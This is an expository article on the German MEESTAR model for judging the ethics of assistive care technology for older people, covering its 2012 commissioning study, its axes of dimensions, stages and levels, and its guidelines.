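# The German Study of 2012–2013 That Produced the MEESTAR Model for the Ethics of Assistive Systems

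## Funding for assistive systems before the ethics study, 2008–2011

MEESTAR is a German model for judging the ethics of care technology. The name abbreviates "Modell zur ethischen Evaluation sozio-technischer Arrangements" (model for the ethical evaluation of socio-technical arrangements). An arrangement is a particular person, the people who help that person and the technology they use. Those who apply the model judge each arrangement as a whole along three axes: seven ethical dimensions, four stages of concern and three levels (individual, organisational and societal). The theologian and ethicist Arne Manzeschke developed the model in 2012 with Karsten Weber, Elisabeth Rother and Heiner Fangerau.

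Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) was already spending tens of millions of euros on assistive systems when it commissioned the study of their ethics. By then it had also paid for three other studies, on users, law and markets.

### What the systems do

BMBF calls the technology "altersgerechte Assistenzsysteme" (age-appropriate assistive systems), which it offers as the best translation of the English label Ambient Assisted Living (AAL). The ministry defines AAL as concepts, products and services that combine new technologies with a person's social surroundings to improve quality of life, above all in old age. Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues (2013) adopted this definition in *Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme*. The social researcher Sibylle Meyer, who advised or evaluated several of the funded projects, stresses the difference between these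 systems and a single aid such as an alarm button. Her *Technische Unterstützung im Alter* (2016) describes networks that link the devices inside a flat with one another and, over the internet, with outside service providers.

BMBF published portraits of the first projects in *Assistenzsysteme im Dienste des älteren Menschen* (assistive systems in the service of older people). In one project, aal@home, engineers planned to build ultra-wideband radio sensors into the walls. These sensors detect a resident's breathing rate, heart rate and position from up to eight metres away, so the system can register whether someone has got up in the morning as usual. Residents carry a card so that the system can distinguish between them. Software combines the readings with other signs of activity, such as light-switch use, and sends a report on the resident's situation to an emergency service that can include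 relatives, the care service, the family doctor and the hospital.

A housing cooperative in Dresden led a cheaper project, AUTAGEF. Single people over 60 lived in about 4,000 of its roughly 17,000 flats. Many people cannot press an alarm button after a fall or a stroke, so the project partners wanted to use the electricity, water, gas and heating meters already in the flats. If nobody made coffee at eight as usual, or the stove stayed on, the system would react in a way the resident had agreed to beforehand, such as by sounding a warning tone, calling a neighbour or relative, or making an emergency call. A third project, Daily Care Journal, was to give nurses, doctors, relatives and neighbours a shared electronic care record, to which sensors would also add entries.

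In each case, help comes sooner or is better suited to the person because others know more about what goes on in the flat, so the ethical difficulty is part of the design.

Manzeschke and colleagues list three hopes for such systems: older people would live at home for longer, their relatives and neighbours would get support, and the costs of care would fall or at least hold steady. The first two matched existing law, since the German long-term care statute gives home care priority over institutional care and relies on families and volunteers to provide much of the care at home.

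The third hope was to save money. At the opening of the German AAL congress in January 2009, Thomas Rachel, parliamentary state secretary at BMBF, calculated that if AAL kept a tenth of elderly people with dementia at home for one more year, the social security system would save 3 billion euros annually. Hans Heinz Zimmer, head of the electrical engineering association VDE, cited a VDE study estimating that telemonitoring could save 30% of the 60 billion euros Germany spent each year on cardiovascular disease. Digital Health's *Germany invests €125m in ambient care* (2009) reports both figures, which are projections by people who were launching a programme. Four years later, Manzeschke and colleagues wrote that evidence of cost-effectiveness was still missing. They added that the mixture of professional services and unpaid private help made it nearly impossible to say what home care cost,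 which leaves no baseline for measuring savings. In 2016 Meyer was still asking for evaluations with large samples. For the programme's field trials of 2011 and 2012, she lists data from four projects with 57 participants in total.

### The calls and their dates

Meyer traces German research on technology for older people from work on assistive devices for disabled people in the 1980s, through SENTHA, a research group on technology in older people's everyday lives (1997–2003), to local trials after 2000. BMBF expanded the scale of this research with its programme "Altersgerechte Assistenzsysteme für ein gesundes und unabhängiges Leben" (age-appropriate assistive systems for a healthy and independent life), which paid for consortia of technology firms, care providers, housing companies, doctors and insurers. According to *AAL auf dem Weg in die Praxis* (2010), the funding call was meant to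 bring results to market fairly soon.

The ministry (BMBF) first announced 17 projects with 45 million euros of public money, part of a wider AAL package of 125 million. By April 2010 there were 18, which the French embassy in Berlin listed in a note, *L'implication de l'Allemagne dans le domaine de l'« assistance à la vie autonome »* (2010). The added project was Motivotion60+, which aimed to encourage physical activity among older people. The listed budgets total about 83 million euros, of which BMBF paid 55% on average. Nearly half, 41 million, was for SmartSenior, a project led by Deutsche Telekom. Its partners worked on an emergency wristband with satellite positioning, medical consultations through the television set, and a car that pulls over and stops by itself when the driver has a medical emergency.

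Sources give different start dates for the programme, mostly because some date the call and others the projects. Meyer dates the call to 2008, while BMBF's brochure *Von der Begleitforschung zur integrierten Forschung* (from accompanying research to integrated research), published in January 2013, gives 2009 as the start. Both dates are consistent with the congress programme, VDE's *Ambient Assisted Living 2. Deutscher AAL-Kongress* (2009), which scheduled short presentations of the selected projects for 28 January 2009, so applicants must have answered the call before then. The projects ran from 2009 to 2012. Manzeschke mentions a new programme line in 2011, which cannot be this call. It may be the second call, whose projects began that year, or "Das Alter hat Zukunft" (old age has a future), a research agenda of the whole federal government. Prognos' *Evaluation der Forschungsagenda „Das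 Alter hat Zukunft“* (2019) dates the agenda's publication to 2011 and treats it as a separate undertaking, under which one BMBF unit supported 165 joint projects up to 2016.

Meyer counts four national calls and 54 projects in all.

| Call | Running time | Projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age-appropriate assistive systems for a healthy and independent life | 2008–2012 | 18 |
| Mobile into old age (barrier-free travel) | 2011–2015 | 14 |
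| Assisted care of tomorrow (technical support for patients, relatives and carers) | 2012–2016 | 12 |
| Human-technology cooperation (systems that support bodily functions) | 2013–2017 | 10 |

### Studies of users, law and markets

Public discussion of the non-technical problems started early. In a 2010 press release for the next AAL congress, *„Robbi, bitte bring mir das Frühstück ans Bett!“* ("Robbi, please bring me breakfast in bed!"), BMBF announced plans to raise the year's funding for the field by 21 million to 30 million euros. In the same release, Rachel pointed to open economic, ethical and legal questions, including data protection and liability, and called for a dialogue across society about which technology older people want. BMBF promised three years of accompanying research to answer such questions.

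Accompanying research, in German *Begleitforschung*, means separate studies that run beside the technical projects. For example, one team builds a sensor floor while another, under its own contract, examines how users, courts or buyers will respond to sensor floors in general. Much of this work is labelled ELSI, which a BMBF funding notice (2013) expands as "Ethical, Legal and Social Implications". In 2010 the Ambassade de France en Allemagne reported that the ministry wanted research on a somewhat longer list of "non-technological barriers": ethics, social questions, ergonomics, law and economics. The stated purpose was to avoid tools that worked technically but were unusable in practice. Calling ethics a barrier treats an ethical objection as one more thing that might keep a product out of people's homes.

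Wolfgang Friesdorf's group at the Technical University of Berlin, which had already taken part in SENTHA, carried out the first study, "Nutzerabhängige Innovationsbarrieren" (user-dependent barriers to innovation), with the company YOUSE in 2009 and 2010. According to BMBF, the study produced a kit for developers, made up of 24 persona cards and a catalogue of 14 methods for involving users. Each card describes a typical user's characteristics and quirks, based on qualitative and quantitative data. Some of the methods are creativity techniques for finding or improving product ideas, and others test whether people can operate a prototype. In the summer of 2010 the researchers took the kit to the 18 projects in three workshops, where members of a panel of older people at the university represented the target groups. BMBF writes that numerous projects took up the suggestions but does not give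 a number.

In 2010 the ministry turned to the data protection authority of Schleswig-Holstein, then headed by Thilo Weichert, for the legal study, which dealt mainly with data protection and liability. In principle, a system may collect and process personal data only with the valid consent of the person concerned. The consent declaration must explain in understandable terms which data the system gathers, for what purpose and who uses them. This rule is hard to meet in a flat where sensors send data to relatives, a care service, a doctor and a hospital at once.

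The study arranged these relations in a three-dimensional matrix, with the data collected on one axis, the actors and systems involved on another and the basic goals of data protection on the third. Developers can use it to look up the legal situation for a given combination of technology and use. The study also concluded that each application needs its own legal assessment, and BMBF responded by giving the projects vouchers for advice from specialist lawyers. The projects asked about medical device law, the protection of their own product rights and service contracts, as well as data and liability.

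Like MEESTAR, the legal matrix places a case in a space with three axes and serves to judge particular applications instead of the technology as a whole. The legal study may have influenced MEESTAR, since it came first and BMBF funded both, but two pieces of evidence suggest that the resemblance is only one of form. BMBF summarises both studies in the same brochure without linking them, and the axes differ in purpose. The legal matrix sorts a case by kind of data, party and goal, while one of MEESTAR's axes uses four stages to grade how serious a concern is, a scale the legal matrix lacks.

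The economic study found the widest gap, between the economic potential of assistive systems and what people were willing to pay for them. Uwe Fachinger of the University of Vechta led it in 2010, together with the Technical University of Berlin and the institute IGEUS. The team estimated how many households might use the systems, what those households could afford and what they were willing to pay. The overall economic potential was between 30 and 80 billion euros, depending on the assumptions, but willingness to pay was between 1 and 5 billion. Even the highest estimate of willingness to pay was only a sixth of the lowest estimate of potential. BMBF concluded that business models needed work, and held workshops on them with the projects in the summer of 2011.

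Manzeschke and colleagues cite another obstacle from the same study. The health and care insurers were reluctant to pay, so buyers would at first have to finance the products privately. The insurers would consider covering them only after proof of an economic or health benefit, and Manzeschke and colleagues found that proof of an economic benefit was missing.

BMBF named ethics as an open question in January 2010, but the ethics study ran in 2012, when the first 18 projects were in their final year. The ministry's brochure gives no reason for starting the projects before the study.

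### What Manzeschke had argued before the commission

Manzeschke was already familiar with the field by then. On 27 January 2009, while still at the University of Bayreuth, he was scheduled to open a workshop on the ethical and legal aspects of AAL at the Berlin congress with a twenty-minute outline of the ethical problems. VDE put the workshop at the end of the first day, the afternoon before BMBF presented the projects it had chosen.

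The study's published results draw on two of his papers from the following years. Manzeschke and colleagues cite the one from 2010 on the meaning of home. On this view, a home is first of all the space where someone lives and meets other people, and it holds the memories that make them who they are. It is more than accommodation that engineers can equip. A sensor in the bedroom wall can therefore do harm even when it works perfectly and the data go only where they should, because it may change what the place is for the person who lives there. Neither data protection law nor a usability test would identify this harm.

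They cite the 2011 paper on responsibility for the argument that modern technology usually combines machines, processes and people, and that what happens in it results from many contributions. When the work is divided, responsibility is divided too. It can then be spread so thinly that nobody feels it, or an organisation can arrange matters so that nobody has it. They call the second danger "organised irresponsibility", a phrase borrowed from the sociologist Ulrich Beck. Manzeschke demanded that those who bear responsibility remain identifiable.

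Manzeschke demands that it be possible to say who is responsible for what, even when an assistive system fails. The aal@home project, which used wall sensors, shows how difficult this can be. Its ten partners included a university that developed the sensors, another that developed the software to interpret the readings, an electronics company that supplied the radio links, and a building-technology firm that connected the system to the house. A welfare association, a care service, a medical practice and a hospital were to receive the reports. If a resident does not get up one morning and no one comes, the sensor may have missed it, the software may have concluded that the resident was sleeping late, or the report may have arrived but gone unread.

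## How the study was commissioned and carried out in 2012

The BMBF ordered the accompanying research on AAL as a whole, and a Berlin agency, VDI/VDE Innovation + Technik GmbH (VDI/VDE-IT), commissioned the ethics study within it. The contract went to the Institut Technik · Theologie · Naturwissenschaften (technology, theology, natural sciences) at the Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität in Munich, which worked with the University of Ulm and the Brandenburg University of Technology in Cottbus. The agency's role appears in the imprint of the study's summary brochure, *Ergebnisse der Studie »Ethische Fragen im Bereich Altersgerechter Assistenzsysteme«* (results of the study on ethical questions in the field of age-appropriate assistive systems; Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues, 2013).

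VDI/VDE-IT, which placed the contract for the study, also designed that brochure. According to the imprint of the ministry's own brochure of the same month, it wrote the ministry's text as well, so the official verdict on the study came from the agency that had commissioned it.

### The authors and their brief

Manzeschke, who had moved from Bayreuth, led the project and headed the Munich institute's office for ethics and anthropology in health care. Elisabeth Rother, who held a bachelor's degree, worked at the same institute. The philosopher Karsten Weber taught general engineering studies at Cottbus and had published on ubiquitous computing and on fairness between generations when health care is rationed. Heiner Fangerau, a professor with a medical doctorate, came from Ulm's institute for the history, theory and ethics of medicine and had written on cultures of ageing and on concepts of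 health and illness. None of the four held a post in nursing or gerontology, so they had to learn much of what they needed to know about daily care from interviews or other people's research.

Manzeschke had wanted to do research of this kind before the commission. Universität Bayreuth's May 2010 press release *Wie viel Technik verträgt die Pflege?* (How much technology can care take?) describes a meeting in Hanover of experts from the sciences, the humanities, care practice and politics. They discussed control, intrusion into people's intimate lives, data security, and what sort of society results when devices take over more and more of the work of caring. The group wanted to produce recommendations, especially for advising users, and planned a research application for 2011. The press release does not mention BMBF, and it is unknown whether that application led to the 2012 contract.

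The study ran for ten months, from January to October 2012. In *Ethische Herausforderungen technologischen Wandels*, a lecture at a conference on service robots and avatars, Manzeschke (2015) says the study was submitted in October 2012.

Manzeschke and colleagues list five aims:

- to identify the main ethical problems in the use of assistive systems;
- to give developers, providers and users an instrument for finding and handling such problems on their own responsibility;
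- to write guidelines for public debate and for individual decisions;
- to examine conflicts between goals, and the points at which a helpful system turns into a burden;
- to name the research still needed.

The second aim shaped the study most. The team was to equip people in the field to judge their own projects, rather than judge the projects for them as an ethics committee would. Those people know the system and can still change it, but many also want it to succeed, and the instrument would have to work despite that.

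### Premises

The team started from the phrase "serious moral questions", which the philosopher of technology Gernot Böhme uses for questions whose answers determine who a society's members are and what kind of society they live in. Manzeschke and colleagues count the use of assistive systems among these questions. It involves deciding how to do justice to older people who need help while supporting them in a life of their own, and how much money and political effort a society will spend on that. Choosing between a sensor and a visiting neighbour to notice falls therefore also raises these moral questions.

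The answers are urgent for two reasons. The political theorist Langdon Winner argued in 1980 that technical systems resemble laws because they set a framework for how people live and work that can last for generations. Choosing to develop one system rather than another is therefore already a moral decision. Manzeschke adds that research money spent on one option is no longer available for the others.

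The other argument, also from 1980, is David Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is so entrenched that changing or withdrawing it is nearly impossible. The ethics study came between these two stages, when engineers in the first projects had made most of the design decisions but the systems were not yet established in ordinary homes.

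Manzeschke and colleagues respond to the dilemma by recommending repeated evaluation, since a person's health, helpers and equipment all change. A later evaluation can catch what an earlier one missed, which helps with foresight. It helps much less with entrenchment, because by then the sensors are in the walls and the relatives are used to the reports. The study addresses this in some of its guidelines, which recommend that users be able to switch a system off and leave the contract.

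The team also ruled out two extremes in ethical debate: raising scenarios so alarming that they stop all further development, and approving technical change without examining it. This is a sensible rule for arguing about an uncertain future, and it still allows a group to reject a particular system. But it leaves in the background whether the ministry should be spending this money on technology at all. Manzeschke and colleagues mention other ways of helping older people live well at home only in their list of further research.

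The last premise concerns responsibility. Manzeschke had raised the danger in 2011 that dividing work leaves nobody responsible, and this became a reason to look at companies and society as well as individuals.

### Why the team judged arrangements instead of devices

The team used these premises to decide what an evaluation should cover. Manzeschke and colleagues argue that older people use assistive systems directly, and that relatives and care staff also use them to look after older people. Evaluators therefore have to consider the device together with what help a specific person needs and who else provides it.

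Reading electricity and water meters for signs of trouble, as planned in Dresden, may be a small intrusion for a tenant whose daughter lives next door and has agreed to take the calls. It could be more intrusive for a tenant with early dementia who no longer understands the consent form, and whose calls go to a stranger.

A limitation of the approach is that a verdict on one arrangement holds only for that case and that moment, so a group that has evaluated a system in one flat cannot certify it for the next. The approach also requires a group of evaluators, mainly because users will see and judge an arrangement quite differently from the companies that develop or sell it. Manzeschke and colleagues want these differences to be discussed openly and each perspective to count in the evaluation.

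### How the team gathered its material

Remarks in different chapters of the brochure allow a rough reconstruction of the method, though not of the order in which the team worked.

One source was the funded projects themselves. Manzeschke and colleagues do not say which ones they analysed or whether they used documents, visits or conversations, but some of the findings recognisably come from them. The projects assumed that users had certain mental and physical abilities, such as being able to take their own blood pressure, which the team doubted people with dementia could do without errors. Many of the planned arrangements also needed a lot of staff, which cast doubt on the hope that technology would relieve the shortage of carers. Some providers were preparing to recruit informal helpers whom they could send at short notice. The team pointed out that people with enough free time for this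 mostly have little or no paid work, so the care of vulnerable people might pass to others who are vulnerable themselves.

The theoretical work drew on medical ethics, the ethics of care, social law, the philosophy of technology and the earlier accompanying studies. One of these studies, Friesdorf's study of users, had found that the products examined were hardly adapted to older people's needs, if at all, and that technology was driving the products' development. For the guidelines, the team consulted existing recommendations, including a 2003 text on the ethics of telemedicine and a set that Meyer had written with Heidrun Mollenkopf in 2010.

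The team then conducted interviews. Manzeschke and colleagues write that the model's seven ethical dimensions come partly from theory and partly from a series of qualitative interviews. They write elsewhere that the guidelines came from theory and from "empirical validation" in expert interviews and focus groups. They do not explain whether the qualitative interviews and the expert interviews were the same. If they were, the validation is weaker than the word implies, because the people who helped shape the categories would also have confirmed guidelines based largely on them.

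Finally, the team held focus-group workshops, in which participants rated an example application of assistive technology. In such a rating, participants consider the situation, including the technology, under one dimension and on one level (care for the individual user, for example), assign it one of four stages of concern, and move on to the next combination. They judge the case as it stands, without comparing it with a hypothetical alternative. They need to know who pays, how reliable the system is, which data it transmits and who is available to help.

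The brochure gives one result from these sessions, which is that the groups always used at least one of the three stages above the lowest, which stands for no ethical concern. From this and the interviews, Manzeschke and colleagues conclude that a system is unlikely to be rated completely harmless in real use. The conclusion is plausible, but the workshops are weak evidence for it. Seven dimensions on three levels make 21 combinations, so a group that worked through all of them would have had 21 chances to find a concern. The scale also has no positive stage, which directs attention to problems. And the participants rated an example the team had chosen, which may have been more or less troubling than the average project.

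### The trials at the end of 2012

According to BMBF, MEESTAR was tried out successfully at the end of 2012 in several research projects connected with care. The ministry describes these trials as transfer, meaning that finished results were passed on to the projects, whereas the focus groups had supplied material for the study. This is consistent with the dates, since the team had submitted its study in October.

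BMBF does not name the projects, but they are more likely to be the 12 projects on assisted care that began in 2012 than the first 18. BMBF writes that the partners were very interested in using MEESTAR again as their projects continued, and funding for the first 18 was about to end.

According to the ministry, researchers and practitioners debated with commitment and became more aware of possible ethical conflicts, early enough to counteract them. Its most useful observation is that a qualified, neutral moderator helped identify the problems. The study's second aim was to enable developers and providers to find ethical problems on their own responsibility, but the first reported trials suggested that they did so better with an outside moderator. This does not necessarily mean that Manzeschke's team failed, since a moderator can guide a discussion and leave the judgement to the participants.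 But a project that wants to use the model this way has to find and pay a moderator.

This is the funder's account, written by the agency that had commissioned the study, and it does not define "successfully". It gives no example of a conflict that a project discovered or a design that its engineers changed. Beside it is a quotation from Alexander Jüptner of Johanniter-Unfall-Hilfe, a charity that provides ambulance and care services. He finds usable models for ethical reflection very helpful in palliative medicine, but does not mention MEESTAR by name. The evidence supports the modest claim that some project teams used the model, found the discussion worthwhile and were willing to repeat it.

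Manzeschke and colleagues also recommend using the model in workshops. They advise interdisciplinary groups because, in their view, an evaluation gains enough depth only when people confront one another with arguments for and against. Manzeschke describes the ideal workshop as a meeting of the partners in a development project, who form a shared picture of the application and decide which parts need special attention and which to drop, at least for now. If those partners are engineers, a housing company and a care provider, the group considers the older person's view only when one of them imagines it.

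### Who took part

The brochure does not give the number of interviews, focus groups or participants, or indicate whether care workers or older people took part. It includes no interview questions or quotations from the conversations. For these details, Manzeschke and colleagues refer readers to a longer final report, which they list as forthcoming and promise as a download during 2013. BMBF already listed a final report among the study's publications in January 2013. Manzeschke, Weber and colleagues (2015) later published *Ethical questions in the area of age appropriate assisting systems* in English with VDI/VDE.

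Remarks in the brochure suggest that the team interviewed few older people or relatives. The term "expert interviews" suggests professionals, although researchers sometimes apply it to experienced users too. Manzeschke and colleagues write that the perspectives and interests of relatives are still little researched, and that nobody has yet studied older people's actual wishes for participation in enough variety. They also call for deeper work on gender and migration. They would probably have had more to report on these points if they had interviewed many older people and relatives. The gap is awkward because they insist that engineers should develop assistive systems with older people and not just for them.

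It also makes some findings hard to assess. Manzeschke and colleagues write, for instance, that their study offers indications that assistive systems could change the form of care and replace human kindness with technology. Such an indication could come from a nurse describing a ward, a developer speculating about the market or a passage in the literature, and these would deserve different weight.

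In the 2015 lecture, Manzeschke said the seven dimensions came from theoretical reflection and "kleine empirische Forschung" (a small piece of empirical research). A handful of interviews can show that a concern exists, including one the literature has missed, but not how common it is or that seven dimensions are enough.

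## What the study published in January 2013

The January 2013 brochure contains the MEESTAR model, 15 guidelines and a list of 12 conflicts that the team found morally delicate. The guidelines concern assistive systems in general. Manzeschke later explained that they are mainly for the people who develop and sell such systems.

Manzeschke and colleagues give evaluators six questions:

- Is the use of this system ethically questionable or not?
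- Which specifically ethical challenges does it raise?
- Can anyone reduce or remove the problems, and how?
- Is any aspect so questionable that nobody should install or use the system at all?
- Has use of the system brought up problems that nobody could foresee during planning?
- Which aspects and functions need particular attention?

The question about unforeseen problems makes sense only once a system is running, so a project that holds a single workshop at the design stage can answer at most five of the six questions.

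### Seven dimensions

The x-axis lists the dimensions, or subjects, under which a group looks for problems. Manzeschke and colleagues do not indicate which dimensions came from theory and which from the interviews. The theoretical sources are easier to trace, because the brochure explains each dimension using the literature and never an interview.

| Dimension | Main sources of the idea | A question for the evaluators |
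| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | Christian mercy, feminist ethics of care | When does well-meant care become paternalism? |
| Self-determination | Moral philosophy since the 18th century, medical ethics, disability rights | How can others support it in people who no longer meet the usual criteria? |
| Safety | Emergency care, safe operation of household technology | What if people feel safer but are not? |
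| Justice | Rival theories of health-care funding | Who gets access, and who pays? |
| Privacy | Liberal thought, psychology | How can designers protect people with cognitive impairments? |
| Participation | German social law, disability rights, a World Health Organization classification | Which forms of participation does the system support or hinder? |
| Self-understanding | Theories of recognition, sociology of medicine | What pressure do common images of technically supported old age create? |

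Care means taking over worry, decisions and responsibility for other people, but only as far as they can no longer manage these themselves. It should serve their self-determination. Technology can be part of care, and some people would rather have a device than a person help them with things that embarrass them.

In the model, privacy is a protected space in which people can behave and plan their lives as they wish. It includes solitude and intimacy with family and friends, so it covers much more than data. This dimension includes Manzeschke's earlier concern about how sensors affect a home.

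Self-understanding, the least familiar of the seven, refers to how people see and value themselves, which depends partly on how others respond to their age or illness. Here the team worries mainly about medicalisation, the spread of medical interpretations into other areas of life. Predictive diagnostics, for example, can turn healthy people into "healthy sick" people who expect to fall ill soon.

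The dimensions overlap. Manzeschke and colleagues call privacy a guarantee of autonomy and regard its loss as a restriction of self-determination, so a group may well record the same bedroom sensor twice. Some dimensions also lack a fixed standard. Under justice, they describe three models without choosing between them: a market model in which users pay for themselves, an egalitarian model in which the community makes up for disadvantages that people did not cause, and a communitarian model in which the state supports ways of life it considers better. Two groups could therefore agree on every fact about a privately sold system and still rate it differently because they disagree about justice.

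### Four stages

The brochure defines each stage on the y-axis in a sentence, and Manzeschke added explanations in his 2015 lecture.

| Stage | Wording in the brochure (translated) | Manzeschke's later explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | The application is completely unobjectionable from an ethical point of view. | Technology takes over a function that raised no moral concerns before and should raise none now. |
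| II | The application is ethically sensitive, but people can take this into account in practice. | Measures such as information, an off switch or data protection are enough. |
| III | The application is extremely sensitive and requires either permanent attention or abstention from its introduction. | The project needs costlier measures, or should wait until the risk is clearer. |
| IV | One must reject the application from an ethical point of view. | The evaluators advise against using the system. |

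The idea of stages goes back to the German dispute over gene technology in the 1990s, when most people were either for it or against it. At the Munich institute that later led the MEESTAR study, a group that included the biochemist Ernst-Ludwig Winnacker and the theologian Trutz Rendtorff wanted to discuss particular treatments instead. *Gentechnik* (gene technology; Winnacker, Rendtorff and colleagues 2002, first published in 1997) arranges interventions in human beings in seven steps, from ethically harmless to radically unacceptable. Step 1 is treating conditions such as diabetes with genetically engineered proteins, and step 7 is changing the human germ line to alter traits of the species, such as intelligence.

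Hacker, Rendtorff and colleagues (2009), in *Biomedizinische Eingriffe am Menschen* (biomedical interventions in human beings), used four stages. The lowest was substitution therapy, which replaces proteins or tissue. The second was therapeutic changes to a patient's genome or cells, the third was germ-line therapy and therapeutic cloning, and the highest was enhancement, which included reproductive cloning.

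Manzeschke's team kept the number of stages and their rising order but changed what a stage is. For Hacker and colleagues, a stage is a kind of treatment, so giving a patient an engineered protein is stage 1 whoever the patient is. In MEESTAR, a stage is a degree of concern about one case. The evaluators assign a stage separately for each combination of dimension and level, without a hypothetical comparison.

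Manzeschke's team published no verdicts on particular systems, so each group using MEESTAR has to reach and defend its own. Winnacker and colleagues, by contrast, had to defend their own verdicts, and for a later edition they rewrote their grounds for rejecting germ-line therapy because the original argument had proved open to attack.

Manzeschke calls the borrowed scheme well proven. In his preface to the 2009 book, Winnacker credits it with making the debate on gene technology more objective. But experts had already ranked the treatments in that debate, so the scheme's success there is little evidence that the partners in a care project can assign stages consistently.

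### Three levels

The z-axis comes from the ethics of technology and business. Writers in both fields, including Günter Ropohl and Peter Ulrich, examine the actions of organisations and societies as well as those of individuals. Companies have to answer for their actions, and a society's responsibility lies in political debate about how its members want to live and what they owe one another.

Such an axis was less necessary for gene therapy, because Hacker and colleagues could treat the doctor as the person who acts and is responsible. No single person has that role when care involves sensors in a flat, a care service and a software company.

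Manzeschke and colleagues introduce the levels as levels of responsibility, but also want evaluators to use them to collect the views of as many of the people concerned as possible. Under privacy on the organisational level, a group could ask whether the care service handles the resident's data properly, or whether the system exposes the service's own nurses by recording their visits. The individual level also combines different viewpoints, because it does not separate a resident from her daughter, and the two may want different things.

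### An illustration: monitoring a person with dementia

The brochure contains no completed rating, so the following case is invented. Its main considerations come from the brochure, but its stages are only one plausible judgement.

An 84-year-old woman with dementia lives alone and has twice left her flat at night. Motion sensors, a mat beside the bed and a contact sensor on the front door send data to her daughter's phone and to a care service. The daughter, who is her legal representative, has consented on her behalf.

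The group starts with care on the individual level. If the woman goes to the door at three in the morning, someone will know within a minute. But the daughter may visit less often if she sees on her phone every evening that all is well. The group chooses stage II because the family can agree on fixed visits.

The evaluators assign stage III to privacy on the individual level. They note that the system records when the woman sleeps, how often she goes to the bathroom and when she has company, and that she cannot object because she cannot follow what it collects.

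When it assesses safety at the organisational level, the group learns that the care service has one nurse on duty at night. If he is with another client, nobody responds to an alarm. This is stage III until the service names a substitute, and stage II after that.

The participants disagree about justice on the societal level, with some choosing stage II and others stage III. The insurer does not pay for the system, so a neighbour with the same illness but no well-off daughter to pay for it goes without.

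Care and privacy conflict when the group tries to improve the arrangement. A camera in the hall would allow better care by showing whether the woman is confused or only fetching a glass of water, but some evaluators would then put privacy at stage IV. If the family kept only the door contact, privacy would fall to stage II, but care would rise to stage III because nobody would know until morning if she slipped in the bathroom.

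Manzeschke and colleagues acknowledge that someone in this position "buys" life at home with a loss of privacy, but write that living at home instead of in an institution can still be the higher form of self-determination. The daughter will probably reason the same way. But the rating procedure excludes comparisons with alternatives, so the group would have to discuss this one separately.

### What the ratings leave open

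The model deliberately has no positive stages. The team requires, at a minimum, that assistive systems do little or no harm, and evaluators may not offset a system's harms against its benefits within the model. This departs from the older scheme, which Winnacker had described as a way of weighing benefits against risks. The change is sensible for workshops of project partners, who have usually spent months explaining the benefits to their funders.

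However, the same passage permits a small harm if those affected agree and a greater benefit outweighs it, so someone has to weigh the benefits. The two rules are compatible if a group first records the harms with MEESTAR and then weighs them against the benefits, but the brochure doesn't explain how to do this. Consent is also hardest to obtain where the harm is most worrying. The woman in the example cannot consent, and her daughter, who consents on her behalf, herself benefits from the system.

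Stage III raises a different difficulty. Its wording covers both a product in use under permanent attention and a product that nobody introduces, so a group that settles on this stage has not yet decided whether to build the system. The 2013 brochure described the stage in only one sentence. Manzeschke later clarified it. He linked waiting to introduce a product with risks that are hard to estimate, which also separates stage III from stage IV, since waiting can end.

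MEESTAR has no rule for combining the ratings. Manzeschke and colleagues expect the ratings to yield a clear overall stage only in the rarest cases, and more often to indicate where the conflicts lie. They reject a quantitative result on principle. Figures may inform an ethical evaluation, but participants have to negotiate how to weigh the values each time.

The brochure does not average the ratings, which is right because twenty ratings at stage I would hide one at stage IV. But one of its guiding questions is whether a single aspect can rule out the whole system, and it leaves open whether one stage IV rating is enough. If the purpose is to secure a minimum, it would be consistent to treat that rating as a veto. A group whose members all want to continue could just as easily treat it as one concern among 21.

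### The 15 guidelines

Each guideline consists of a main sentence and an explanation. The team offers them as a proposal open to correction. Nearly all the main sentences are recommendations, and only those on safety and liability contain the word "must".

Four guidelines, on self-determination, limited self-determination, informed consent and contracts, protect the user's will. A system should make a decision only if the user has agreed to that step in advance. Fully automatic systems that decide for themselves should therefore undergo special scrutiny, though the guideline does not specify who should carry it out or what they should check.

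Users should also, in principle, be able to switch a system off themselves, temporarily or permanently, and both they and the providers should know how. Those involved have to settle who is responsible and liable when a system is off, and explain the rules in plain language. For example, if a man turns off his fall alarm, his family and the care service need to know beforehand who is responsible for checking on him.

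For people with dementia, the guidelines recommend a separate examination that takes account of their presumed wishes, which they will ideally have recorded early, together with relatives. The off switch is harder to reconcile with dementia. Elsewhere in the brochure, the team considers designing systems so that users with dementia cannot interfere with them, because a mistake could have serious consequences. Those users would have no off switch. Manzeschke and colleagues suggest modular systems that match the degree of assistance to the person's remaining self-determination, with continuous evaluation of the fit, but someone would still have to decide when to remove the switch.

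The guideline on contracts recommends a thorough trial before any long-term commitment, and a way out for users who feel watched or uneasy.

Two guidelines deal with privacy and data protection. Providers should make warning messages anonymous wherever possible and otherwise replace names with pseudonyms. These measures have limits, since whoever answers an emergency call has to find the right flat.

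Another five guidelines cover safety, ease of use, liability, training and the general responsibility of providers. According to the safety guideline, neither technical faults nor human error may endanger anyone's health. No alarm system could meet that standard if it were taken literally, because people rely on the system and it will sometimes fail.

The remaining four guidelines concern older people's place in society: participation, justice, images of old age, and discrimination. Under these guidelines, access should not depend on income, education or a liking for technology, and providers should avoid portraying older people either only as frail or only as fit and disciplined. The guideline on discrimination also includes a warning that people may begin to arrange their day around a device's routines and readings.

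All of MEESTAR's seven dimensions except care and self-understanding have a guideline of the same name. The nearest equivalent for care is the last guideline, on the responsibility of providers, which states that the main purpose of assistive systems is to usefully supplement human help.

### Tipping points

Manzeschke and colleagues take the term "tipping point" from ambiguous pictures, which a viewer can see as one image or another but never as both at once. They use it for the moment when a helpful arrangement becomes a burden. They focus more on how an arrangement changes over time than on the mixed effects of technology as such.

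The conflict they call "burden and relief" is the clearest case. A system takes over a task so that someone can live at home for longer, but without practice the person may lose an ability that living at home requires. Suppose a device turns off the stove whenever its owner forgets. After some years the owner may have stopped thinking about the stove, and will be in more danger than before if the device fails. Because this danger develops as the owner's habits change, an evaluation at the time of installation would have found the relief and missed the burden. The levels can also conflict here, since an individual may be glad to give up a chore that society would prefer people to keep doing.

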